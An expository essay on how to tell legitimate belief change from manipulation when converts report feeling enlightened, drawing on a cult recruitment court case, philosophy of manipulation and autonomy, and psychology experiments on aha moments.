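# Telling legitimate belief change from manipulation when the person feels enlightened

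## Why is a feeling of enlightenment hard to judge?

People who change their minds about subjects such as religion, politics or the climate sometimes describe the change as waking up or finally seeing clearly. Some of them followed evidence, while others spent time with somebody who lied to them, cut them off from friends or wore them down. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists of religion and judges have tried to tell these cases apart, often in disputes over groups that critics call cults. Researchers who measure how well AI systems persuade people now have the same problem, because a participant can report a moment of clarity and no pressure after talking to a chatbot.

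Two people can both say "I finally see clearly" even though one has checked the evidence and the other has come back from a retreat whose organisers hid its purpose. Both examples resemble real cases.

In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), the physicist Richard Muller called himself "a converted skeptic". He had found problems in earlier climate studies that made him doubt whether global warming existed. He founded a project to analyse temperature data, worked on it with a dozen scientists, and concluded that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were correct. A year later he wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

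The retreat comes from *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a Supreme Court of California case. In January 1979 two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection and they said no, but they were recruiting for the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. That night a van took him to what he understood to be a farm for relaxation. Lectures, exercise and group discussion filled the day, and a member walked with him even to the bathroom. On the twelfth day someone told him which organisation it was. He was angry and confused, but he stayed, gave the Church $6,000 and became a formal member. He left only after deprogrammers (people whom families hired to make a member renounce a group) abducted him and spent three days trying to change his mind.

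The court set out this account before any trial had tested it, but the Church conceded, for the purposes of argument, that its members had knowingly misrepresented who they were. Molko and a second former member, Tracy Leal, said that their beliefs as members had been sincere. In *How cults think*, Benscoter describes how quickly such a belief can form. At 17 she joined a peace walk without knowing that most of the walkers belonged to Moon's church, and within a week she believed that Moon was the returned Christ and that God had specially chosen her as a disciple. So sincerity does not distinguish the case of the retreat from the case of the temperature records.

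*Belief revision* is any change in what someone believes, or in how confidently they believe it, from any cause. *Conversion* is a broad change of worldview, usually with changes in identity, loyalties and daily life. Muller used the word loosely for a new view on a scientific question. Molko's change was a conversion in the full sense. Some scholars reserve the term for sudden and drastic changes, but Rambo (1989), in *Conversion*, treats it as a process that unfolds over time among people, institutions and events. *Engineered change* is belief change that someone else planned and worked to produce. It includes teaching and therapy, so the term implies no wrongdoing.

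*Manipulation* here means influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. This is a working definition, because philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is essentially bypassed reason, trickery or pressure. An *insight report* is a person's statement that they had a sudden realization, or "aha" moment.

### Warrant and process

Muller and Molko came to their beliefs in different ways, but this does not show that one belief is sound and the other unsound. A belief is *warranted* when the person's evidence and reasons support it. This is separate from whether the process that led to the belief respected the person's reasoning, and all four combinations occur. The people in this table are invented, except for the physicist.

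| | Fair process | Manipulative process |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted belief** | A physicist doubts global warming, analyses the temperature data and changes his view. A juror weighs honest testimony and convicts a man whom DNA evidence later clears. | A smoker has read accurate cancer figures and shrugged them off. A relative fakes a cancer diagnosis, and the smoker finally accepts that smoking is dangerous. |
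| **Unwarranted belief** | A friend honestly reports that a herb cured her cold, and the listener concludes that it cures colds in general. | After four days of little sleep and constant company, a guest accepts on the leader's word alone that the leader can read minds. |

The juror reached a false belief through fair argument and had good grounds for it. The smoker has evidence for a true belief but holds it because of a lie. Whether the relative did wrong is a separate question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes identifying manipulation from judging it immoral. Someone who sees a skilfully forged document and has no reason to suspect it may have good grounds for a false belief, so a person can reason well throughout and still be manipulated.

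Anyone in the table could sincerely say "I finally see clearly".

Molko's own case can be matched to a column of the table but not to a row. The concession about recruitment points to the right-hand column, at least for how he got to the retreat. The row depends on whether his new belief was true, and nobody in the litigation could settle that, because American courts may ask whether a religious belief is sincere but not whether it is true. The Supreme Court of California also left open whether the Church had "brainwashed" him, holding only that experts disagreed and that this left a factual question for trial.

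### Markers and likelihood ratios

A *marker* is an observable feature that is more common in one kind of belief change than in the other. How much it is worth depends on how much more common it is, and the usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(marker | warranted) / P(marker | manipulated)

The numerator is the share of warranted changes that show the marker, and the denominator is the share of manipulated changes that show it. These groups can overlap, as the table shows with the smoker, who belongs to both. The simplest way to avoid this overlap is to compare warranted beliefs from a fair process with unwarranted beliefs from a manipulative one, which are in opposite corners of the table.

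Suppose 100 people were persuaded fairly, 100 were manipulated, and all 200 feel enlightened. An interviewer asks each of them to state the best case against their new belief. In the fair group 60 can do it, compared with 20 in the manipulated group, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. Of the 80 people who pass, 60 came from the fair group, so passing raises the probability that a person was persuaded fairly from 50% to 75%.

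Now the interviewer asks whether they had a moment of sudden realization, and 80 people in each group say yes. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. Of the 160 who say yes, half came from the fair group, the same share as before anyone asked. The 40 who say no also split evenly, so the absence of an insight report is equally uninformative. Insight reports are common among people with warranted beliefs, but they would be evidence of warranted belief only if they were less common among manipulated people.

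The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the starting point matters too. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives an example in which 10% of a population has diabetes, and a positive blood-sugar test with a ratio of 12 raises the probability of diabetes to 57%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* lists ratios between 2 and 5 as a small increase in likelihood. If manipulation accounted for nine in ten changes of belief at a retreat, a ratio of 3 would give a person who could state the opposing case only a 25% chance of belonging to the fair group.

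In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer (1999) illustrates the same idea with the example of a fever, in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause it. A report of insight may likewise be decent evidence that a person's outlook has changed but no evidence of how it changed. Heuer also warns against ruling out deception just because no one has found signs of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few. Similarly, people who report feeling no pressure may still have been manipulated, because a skilled manipulator will not leave them feeling pushed.

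In the Molko litigation, the two former members said they had joined the Church because it satisfied their "personal concerns and anxieties". The lower courts thought this contradicted the former members' experts, who claimed that deception had kept them there. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, because the theory of coercive persuasion holds that recruiters amplify a person's anxieties and then offer relief from them. Someone who converted freely would give the same explanation, so the explanation cannot show whether a conversion was coerced.

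In practice, reports of insight may be more common in one group than the other. If organisers design a retreat to produce revelations, for example, such reports might come from 90% of manipulated people and 60% of people whose beliefs changed legitimately. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.67 (60% divided by 90%), and a glowing account of sudden clarity would count slightly against the change being legitimate. The true ratio is an empirical question, and laboratory research on insight has some bearing on it.

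### Process markers and outcome markers

*Process markers* are features of how someone carried out the influence, such as deception and isolation. Molko's account contains many possible examples, including the denial at the bus stop, the constant escort, and the visit from his parents during which Church members were always present. *Outcome markers* are features of the person afterwards, such as whether they can state the opposing case. A report of insight would also be an outcome marker if such reports turned out to be more common after manipulation than after legitimate belief change, or the reverse.

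Process markers mainly show whether the influence respected a person's reasoning, while an outcome marker, such as a grasp of the counterarguments, is better evidence of whether the belief is warranted. Comparing opposite corners hides this difference, because a marker that separates the physicist from the guest at the mind-reader's retreat might track only warrant. It would then fail to detect that the smoker was manipulated.

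California's courts found the process of recruitment much easier to examine than the conversion itself. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), parents had obtained legal control over their adult children to remove them from the Unification Church. An appeals court reversed the orders, reasoning that a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion produced a conversion is already judging the faith. In *Molko*, the Supreme Court of California allowed the fraud claim to proceed because it concerned conduct: hiding the Church's identity to bring outsiders into a highly structured setting. The courts drew this distinction for constitutional reasons, so the rulings are not evidence that process markers are more accurate.

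Judging a conversion by the recruiters' methods has an obvious weakness. The same methods can reach many people and persuade few of them; as Rambo points out, most people say no to conversion. A record of what recruiters did therefore shows what a convert went through, but not what changed the convert's mind. Some of the methods are also common in places nobody calls manipulative. The court remarked that a novice entering a monastery also submits to coercive influence, but does so knowingly. On that view, a strict daily schedule is weak evidence of manipulation, and concealing the schedule's purpose is better evidence.

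An interviewer can collect outcome markers without access to the group, but the person may give the right answers because they have rehearsed them or are simply articulate.

### The missing record

The invented calculation assumed that we already knew who belonged in which group. Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing its results with those of the best existing test, called the *reference standard*, on the same patients. To evaluate a marker of manipulation, a researcher would similarly need a record of who had been manipulated that did not depend on the marker itself.

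Three bodies of research are relevant. The first is on conversion to a new belief, and the second is on people who leave groups. In the second, CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go* describes converts for whom a group at first seems a perfect fit, and who later find that they had not known all there was to know. The third is on *deradicalization* (giving up the beliefs that justified violence) and *disengagement* (giving up the violent activity). It covers people whose professed change of heart officials have to assess, sometimes with public safety at stake.

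None of the three has an agreed record. Religious groups have their own standards of "genuine" conversion, but Rambo observes that each group defines and elicits the kind it recognises, and he urges scholars to describe conversions without ruling on which are real. Later renunciation is also an unreliable benchmark. Molko renounced the Church after three days with deprogrammers, which was itself an engineered change. In another transcript of the same talk, *How cults rewire the brain*, Benscoter says that her family had her deprogrammed after about five years and that she then became a deprogrammer. A researcher who treats renunciation as proof that the original conversion was manipulated is assuming that the second change of mind was the legitimate one.

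Even basic evaluations of deradicalization programmes are scarce. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* searched the literature up to 2019 and found that only 17 of 11,836 studies evaluated a programme robustly enough to include. In *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions*, Glazzard and Jones (2020) list 22 constraints on such work, including the lack of agreed definitions for basic terms such as "radicalisation". Even a perfect evaluation of whether people left extremism would not show whether the programme had reasoned with them or manipulated them.

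*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods medicine uses when it has no perfect benchmark. One is to have a panel of experts classify each case. An earlier dispute suggests that experts might not be able to settle what counts as manipulation. In 1987 a task force led by the psychologist Margaret Singer, who was also an expert for Molko and Leal, submitted a report on deceptive persuasion to the American Psychological Association (1987). One outside reviewer wrote that the field had "no good, hard data". The responsible board rejected the report for lack of scientific rigour, but left the dispute unresolved because it did not have enough information to take a position.

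Another method combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, which must leave out the marker under study. If researchers class people as manipulated partly because they cannot state the opposing case, they will find that manipulated people cannot state it simply because of how they defined the group. This error is known as incorporation bias. A third method, latent class analysis, uses statistics to infer the hidden groups from how several tests agree and disagree. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about how the tests depend on one another can all fit the data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

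An experimenter can partly solve the problem by deceiving some participants at random and dealing openly with the rest. The experimenter then knows exactly who was deceived, but not which of them would have reached the same belief anyway. Such a study also covers only minutes or days of mild influence on volunteers, whereas Molko spent weeks at the retreats before he joined.

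## What makes a change of belief legitimate?

In an invented case, a nurse called Nadia signs up for a free weekend course on burnout. The organisers do not mention that they belong to a religious movement. Its founder teaches that exhaustion comes from debts incurred in past lives, and that only his form of meditation clears them. Nadia hears talks and testimonies for fifteen hours a day. On the Sunday night, the teaching seems to explain her divorce, her back pain and her dread of work, and she weeps with relief. A month later, a member tells her who ran the course. Two years on, she belongs to the movement, believes the teaching and approves of how she came to believe it. She says that if the leaflet had named the movement, she would have stayed at home and missed the most important thing in her life.

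Nadia endorses both her new belief and the process that led to it. Her endorsement cannot show that the change was legitimate, because people can endorse both while someone is still deceiving them. Philosophers have looked for a better test in what the influencer did, in the convert's history, and in what converts should think when they learn that history.

### Accounts of manipulation

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it excludes guilt trips and most other everyday tactics. It also excludes Nadia's weekend, since she listened, asked questions and drew conclusions. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

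Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators don't bypass the target's reasoning but need it to function, because they exploit it to make the person respond badly to the reasons they have. He writes about reasons for action, but the idea carries over to belief and fits the weekend rather well, since the organisers gave Nadia plenty to reason about and controlled what it was.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition is appealing because people who know that someone is trying to steer them can allow for it. Nadia knew that the speakers wanted to convince her of something, but not that they wanted to recruit her. On this account, they manipulated her that weekend, whatever she says about it two years later.

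Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be open. In one of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee tries to win a promotion by openly tempting a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not have manipulated a buyer who happened to notice. Whether the salesman was manipulative would then depend on the buyer's alertness, or even on luck. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply, with some justice, that trying to manipulate someone is different from succeeding.

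Robert Noggle's 1996 account concerns the state that the manipulator tries to produce. It holds that beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what is relevant. Manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of such norms. Philosophers disagree about whose standards apply. If the influencer's own standards apply, sincere organisers manipulated Nadia only about the nature of the course, since they think the rest of what they taught her is true. If the standards are objective, whether they manipulated her about the rest depends partly on whether people really have debts from past lives. Judging the process would then require first judging the doctrine, which the American courts refused to do in the Unification Church cases.

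Klenk avoids both difficulties. On his definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method for bringing that about without regard to whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Sincere people can therefore be manipulative. If the organisers chose fifteen-hour days because long days produce members, and would have done so whether or not the schedule helped anyone assess the teaching, they acted manipulatively even if the teaching is entirely true. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" wrongly suggests that manipulators are lazy, when many plan in great detail.

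Under this broad definition, parents who get small children to behave without appealing to reasons count as manipulators, which Klenk accepts because he does not treat the word as a criticism. The definition may also cover software that selects whatever keeps people engaged, even if nobody intended any particular trick. But Klenk defines only manipulative action and leaves open what it is for a person to be manipulated. An investigator using his account would therefore look at the organisers' plans and training materials, but would have little guidance on what to ask Nadia.

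Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected with deception, pressure, the inhibition of deliberation and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen holds that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If they are right, researchers will have to weigh several imperfect markers rather than rely on a single test.

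### Endorsement and personal history

Theories of autonomy start with the person whose beliefs changed. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contains the best-known proposal, which concerns desires. People have preferences about which of their desires should move them to act. One addict hates the craving that drives him, while another, the "willing addict", is content with it. Philosophers call this a *structural* account because it depends on how a person's attitudes fit together now. Frankfurt accepted that how they came to fit makes no difference. If the same approach applies to beliefs, Nadia's conversion is fully her own.

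Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a standard counterexample to structural accounts, which judge autonomy by a person's present attitudes. Ann is a philosopher who works all hours because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is equally talented but, having thought about her life, prefers a more varied one. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth wakes up, works like Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of doing so. A structural account has to treat the two women alike because their present attitudes match. Mele concludes that Beth's devotion is not autonomous in the way Ann's is, and the difference can only lie in their pasts.

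The problem also arises in ordinary life. To endorse a process, a person must judge it by some standard, such as how open a teacher ought to be or how much a feeling of relief proves. A process that changes beliefs can change those standards too. The movement taught Nadia that burdened people flee the truth when they hear it too plainly, and by that standard the concealment was kind. She would approve whether the organisers were wise or had merely found a technique that works, so her approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Asking whether she endorses her own endorsement does not help, because she would use the same standards to answer.

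None of this shows that her belief is illegitimate. A chemistry degree also teaches students the standards by which they later judge the degree. But her endorsement can't be used as evidence that the change was legitimate, so that judgment has to rest on something else.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist that development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. They must also not be deceiving themselves, and nothing may have been suppressing their ability to reflect. Nadia fails this test. She says that she would have stayed at home if she had known, which she means as praise for the concealment, but she is also admitting that she would have resisted. Christman later moved towards asking whether people would feel alienated from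 an attitude when they reflect on how it arose. Nadia does not feel alienated, so the verdict depends on whether the test uses her view from before the change or her view now.

Neither Nadia's present standards nor her earlier ones are a safe basis for judging her change of belief. She may have absorbed her present standards from the movement, but her earlier ones may have reflected prejudice. Imagine a man who despises climate scientists and attends a lecture only because a friend lied about the subject. The lecture presents sound data, and he changes his mind. Like the earlier Nadia, he would have resisted, and his friend did trick him, but his new belief is warranted. Past resistance is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a belief is warranted than about whether the person agreed to the process that produced it.

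Sarah Buss goes further and argues that the wrong in manipulation has little to do with autonomy. Manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices, and courtship involves a good deal of manipulation that people would not want to abolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who decides to leave an abusive partner but then wavers. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, and she may be more autonomous as a result. Nadia could say the same of her weekend if she now runs her life better than before. A good outcome may excuse the manipulation, but it does not make the process fair, and it would still have been better for the friend and the organisers to find an honest way.

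### When origins should lower confidence

Nadia might accept all this and ask why it should make her any less sure. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about himself, which is the starting point of Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later realised that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to believe in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

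Vavova calls a factor an *irrelevant influence* on a belief if it influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some irrelevant influence, so if that were enough to make a belief unjustified, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything. Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view, that people with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova thinks this goes too far. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief, even though they have learned nothing about Maine.

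Her solution is that learning about an influence on a belief should lower a person's confidence in it when the influence is evidence of error. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the disputed belief or the reasoning behind it. People do not have to prove their own reliability from scratch, which nobody could do for all their beliefs at once.

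Other philosophers give even less weight to bare facts about a belief's origins. Roger White argues that such facts get their force from something else, such as disagreement among people who have thought about the question equally well. Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), doubts that critics can generally undermine beliefs by exposing their contingent origins. Schoenfield, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, in which case some worries about upbringing go away. People who learn that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere may have learned only that they would have held a different reasonable belief. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards, for example through wishful thinking, and that an influence can be evidence that they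 did.

This gives a way to sort the facts about Nadia's weekend. She went because a colleague happened to leave a leaflet in the staff room, and she can ignore that luck. It matters a great deal that the organisers chose which former participants would speak. They could have found grateful ones whether or not the teaching was true, so the testimonies lose most of their value as evidence. The long days matter too if tired people accept weaker arguments.

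It also answers the objection that the organisers did nothing special because every belief has non-rational causes. Every change of belief has such causes, so their presence alone cannot distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation. Particular causes still can, if they make error more likely or if someone exploited them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates exploitation with a crowded subway train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. One man deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him.

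Nadia will probably defend her belief with the many arguments she now has. According to an essay on Big Think, these may not help, because they cannot support the belief if the suspect influence is what made them compelling. But if Nadia discounts everything she learned from the movement, she is left with the opinions of someone who would have avoided it, and those had irrelevant influences too. Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origins causes worry without justifying giving the belief up, and argues that people in this position have a reason to address the worry. Nadia could do so by reading the movement's critics or talking to members who left, and an observer can see whether she does.

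### What the earlier self could not assess

Nadia may answer that her earlier self was in no position to judge. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) offers some support. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise, as seeing colour for the first time would. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent can be both. Becoming a vampire is both in Paul's imaginary example, where all the vampires are delighted with the change and say that no human can understand it. They may be right, but they are judging with preferences they gained by becoming vampires. People facing such a choice cannot compare the outcomes in the usual way, because they do not know what the new life would be like and may not keep their current values. Paul suggests that they can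 instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

This weakens any test that lets the earlier self decide whether the change was legitimate. Perhaps Nadia had never felt at peace and could not have known what it was worth. She can learn from the experience what the meditation feels like and how much she values it, but it cannot show that debts from past lives caused her exhaustion, because relief from rest, company or a week without night shifts would feel the same.

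Paul's suggestion also applies only when people know they are choosing a transformation. The organisers kept that from Nadia. She may be right that she could not have assessed the new life beforehand, but she could still have decided whether to take the risk.

### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) helps explain Nadia's moment on the Sunday night. Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. Nobody has time to get to the bottom of every question, so people keep thinking while they feel confused and move on once things feel clear. This habit is sensible, but it lets anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

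To work out how someone could fake the feeling of understanding, Nguyen asks what real understanding is like. When people come to understand something, facts that did not fit before suddenly do. Afterwards they can easily sort new cases, generate explanations and explain the subject to others. A manipulator will therefore want a system with simple categories that apply to everything. Honest inquirers have to get things right, which limits how neat their theories can be, but a manipulator can adjust a system until it is as satisfying as possible. The founder's teaching is this kind of system, since once Nadia accepts it, she can explain any patient's illness in a sentence.

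Experiments on what psychologists call *fluency*, the ease with which people process information, offer some support for part of this. People were more likely to believe a statement in a more legible typeface. That effect is much smaller than a religious conversion, and Nguyen presents the larger claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He expects the danger to be greatest on subjects where mistakes are hard to detect. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall down, but there is no such check on claims about morality or debts from past lives.

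A well-designed system can also deal with criticism in advance, which Endre Begby calls *evidential pre-emption*. Suppose Nadia is 60% confident in the founder, who has warned that doctors will attack him. She thinks an attack is 95% likely if he is right and 50% likely if he is a fraud, so when the attack comes, her confidence rises to 74%. But her 50% is too low, because doctors would attack a fraud at least as readily. If she put the chance at 95% in both cases, the attack alone would leave her confidence at 60%, and she would have to look at what the doctors said. Nguyen adds that explaining an attack so easily feels good, and that this pleasure makes the system seem even clearer.

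Nguyen advises people to become suspicious of ideas that feel too clear, much as they have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. This is a crude rule for sorting beliefs, since the theory of evolution also explains a great deal from a few principles, and students can find it thrilling. False clarity can also arise without a manipulator. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the way bureaucracies reduce complicated values to standard numbers. Administrators often have good reason to use such numbers, but students may then start to judge their own education mainly by their grade averages. The feeling of clarity is therefore a poor guide, and whether people keep asking questions afterward should be a better one.

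### Candidate markers

Five markers follow from these theories. The first and fourth are process markers, though the fourth also depends on the convert's attitudes. The others are outcome markers.

| Marker | Why it might matter | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about aims | People cannot allow for an aim they do not know about (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum). | The organisers hid the movement's role for a month. |
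| Sensitivity to counterevidence | A belief should respond to signs of error (Vavova), and a system can disarm them in advance (Nguyen). | She treats criticism from doctors as confirmation. |
| Ability to state the opposing case | False clarity ends inquiry before people reach the objections (Nguyen). | She can say why critics are burdened, but not what they argue. |
| Freedom to consult others | Independent reasons have to come from outside the process (Vavova). | She may talk to anyone, but trusts only members. |
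| Survival of disclosure | A belief that depended on concealment should weaken when the concealment ends (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum). | She learned the truth and stayed. |

*Openness about aims* bears directly on how a belief changes, but brief concealment can be harmless. A teacher may set a puzzle without revealing its point because students reason better that way. Klenk's examples show that people can also manipulate openly.

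*Sensitivity to counterevidence* is easy to mismeasure, because a belief that barely moves may simply be well supported. A physicist, for example, should not stop believing in global warming after one cold winter. A fair test would present strong and weak objections and check whether the strong ones move the person more.

The *ability to state the opposing case* has to mean stating it in terms that opponents would accept, which is a different skill from explaining why they disagree. Nadia can talk fluently about the critics, but Nguyen's argument implies that a seductive system provides this kind of fluency.

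*Freedom to consult others* involves more than being able to reach them. Nguyen distinguishes an *epistemic bubble*, whose members do not hear the other side, from an *echo chamber*, whose members hear it but do not trust it. An investigator could detect a bubble from a record of visits and phone calls, but not an echo chamber. Distrust can also be justified, so the investigator would need to know how it arose and whether any outsider could overcome it.

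*Survival of disclosure* is the hardest to interpret. The smoker whose relative faked a cancer diagnosis can keep his belief after learning of the lie, because accurate figures support it, so survival does not rule out manipulation. Someone whose only evidence was a skilful forgery should drop the belief on learning of the forgery. Nadia's belief survived as well, but the movement gave her a reason to approve of the concealment before she had time to think about it. In a more informative test, someone with no stake in the movement would tell her what the organisers did and why, then ask what grounds for the teaching remain once she sets aside the testimonies they selected.

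## Can people tell from the inside that they were influenced?

Nadia, the nurse who joined a movement after a free course on burnout, has evidence about her conversion that no observer can see directly. She knows how it felt when the teaching made sense to her, and she remembers what she used to believe and why she changed her mind. Psychologists have tested both kinds of evidence, mostly with puzzles, surveys and short texts. A feeling of insight is a fairly good sign that a puzzle answer is right, but people can easily mistake what the feeling is about. They can also misremember their old beliefs, or misjudge what changed them, without noticing.

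### Insight on problems that have an answer

Part of the case for trusting insight comes from *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016), which reports four experiments with timed puzzles. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had about 15 seconds to find a fourth that would form a compound with each ("apple"). After answering, they said whether the solution had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out in steps.

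Otto's summary for Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, reports that 94% of insight answers to word puzzles were correct, against 78% of analytic ones. When people had to identify the object in a scrambled picture, 78% of insight answers were correct, against 42% of analytic ones. The word-puzzle experiment had only 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* But Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, later tested more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle and found that insight answers were more accurate on all of them. On the hardest kind, most insight answers were still wrong, with 38% correct against 19% of analytic ones.

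Salvi and colleagues suggest that insights are more often correct because they come complete or not at all, whereas people who are running out of time can answer before they finish an analysis. Answers given in the last five seconds were often wrong, and most of those wrong answers came from analysis. The deadline therefore probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. Someone who spends months checking a belief has no such deadline, and these experiments don't show that sudden insight is more reliable than that kind of checking.

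The feeling of insight was a less reliable guide in a study of magic tricks. In *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017), 70 students watched short films of a professional magician and tried to work out how he did each trick. They rated how much each solution felt like an aha moment, from 0 to 100, without being told whether it was correct. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 and incorrect ones 52.3, so the feeling was somewhat informative. But students rated 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions (37%) higher than the average correct one.

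If about half of the 654 correct solutions were rated above the average for correct solutions, a rating that high appeared in 50% of correct solutions and 37% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. Because the tricks were hard and most solutions were wrong, roughly 327 of these strong insights would have been correct and 417 incorrect. A student with a strong aha moment was more likely to be wrong than right, even though correct solutions produced stronger feelings on average.

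True and false insights may feel subtly different, but the differences Danek and Wiley found would not much help even a careful person judge a single revelation. They asked about pleasure, surprise, suddenness, relief, certainty and eagerness to continue. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty went with strong aha ratings whether or not the solution was right. Relief helped to predict the rating only for correct solutions, and surprise only for incorrect ones. These differences were small and came from hundreds of solutions.

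A report of an aha moment may not describe how the person reached the idea. According to the traditional theory, people have an insight when they replace a misleading way of seeing a problem with a better one. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested this with 377 students and four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three of them. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, tried to solve the puzzle, and then rated how much the solution had felt like an aha moment. Students whose first move was correct gave the strongest ratings, whereas the theory predicts that the strongest ratings would come from students who started with a wrong move and then solved the puzzle.

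Wiley and Miller propose that people infer an aha moment from cues such as pleasure and ease, much as they infer that they have understood a text because it was easy to read. They acknowledge that some students may have changed their view of a puzzle before writing anything down. If the proposal is right, though, "I suddenly saw it differently" may mean mainly that the idea came easily and felt good. Nadia's experience on Sunday night would then be weak evidence about both how she reached her belief and whether it is true.

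### Mistaking what an insight is about

In the studies described so far, people had an insight about the same answer they were judging. Other researchers have given people an insight about one thing and asked them to judge another.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, showed 300 people 26 statements, half true and half false, each with one word scrambled into an anagram. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea", which is false because the islands belong to Australia. Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, and if they ran out of time, the answer appeared on the screen. They then reported whether they had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was.

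Participants rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even though working out that a word is "Indonesia" provides no evidence about who owns the islands. The effect was strongest when they also reported an aha moment (d = 0.629, measured in standard deviations). By the usual convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Two years later, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tried the method on claims that, unlike those about islands, can't be settled by looking at a map. In one trial, a participant sees "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl" and has 15 seconds to solve the anagram. The next page shows the finished sentence, "Free will is a powerful illusion". The participant rates it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and then says whether solving the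 anagram produced an aha moment. A comparison group only rates the finished sentences.

The first experiment recruited 3,000 Americans and used half of them as a replication sample. In the first half, claims were rated 7.21 on average after an aha moment and 6.35 without one, on a scale with a midpoint of 6.5. In the second half, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. A typical claim therefore moved from about neutral to slightly believable. The gap remained among anagrams that people had solved correctly, which suggests that it did not come simply from solving them. The effect is small (d of about 0.25) and far from a change of worldview, but it came from an insight that took a few seconds to produce and had no bearing on the claim.

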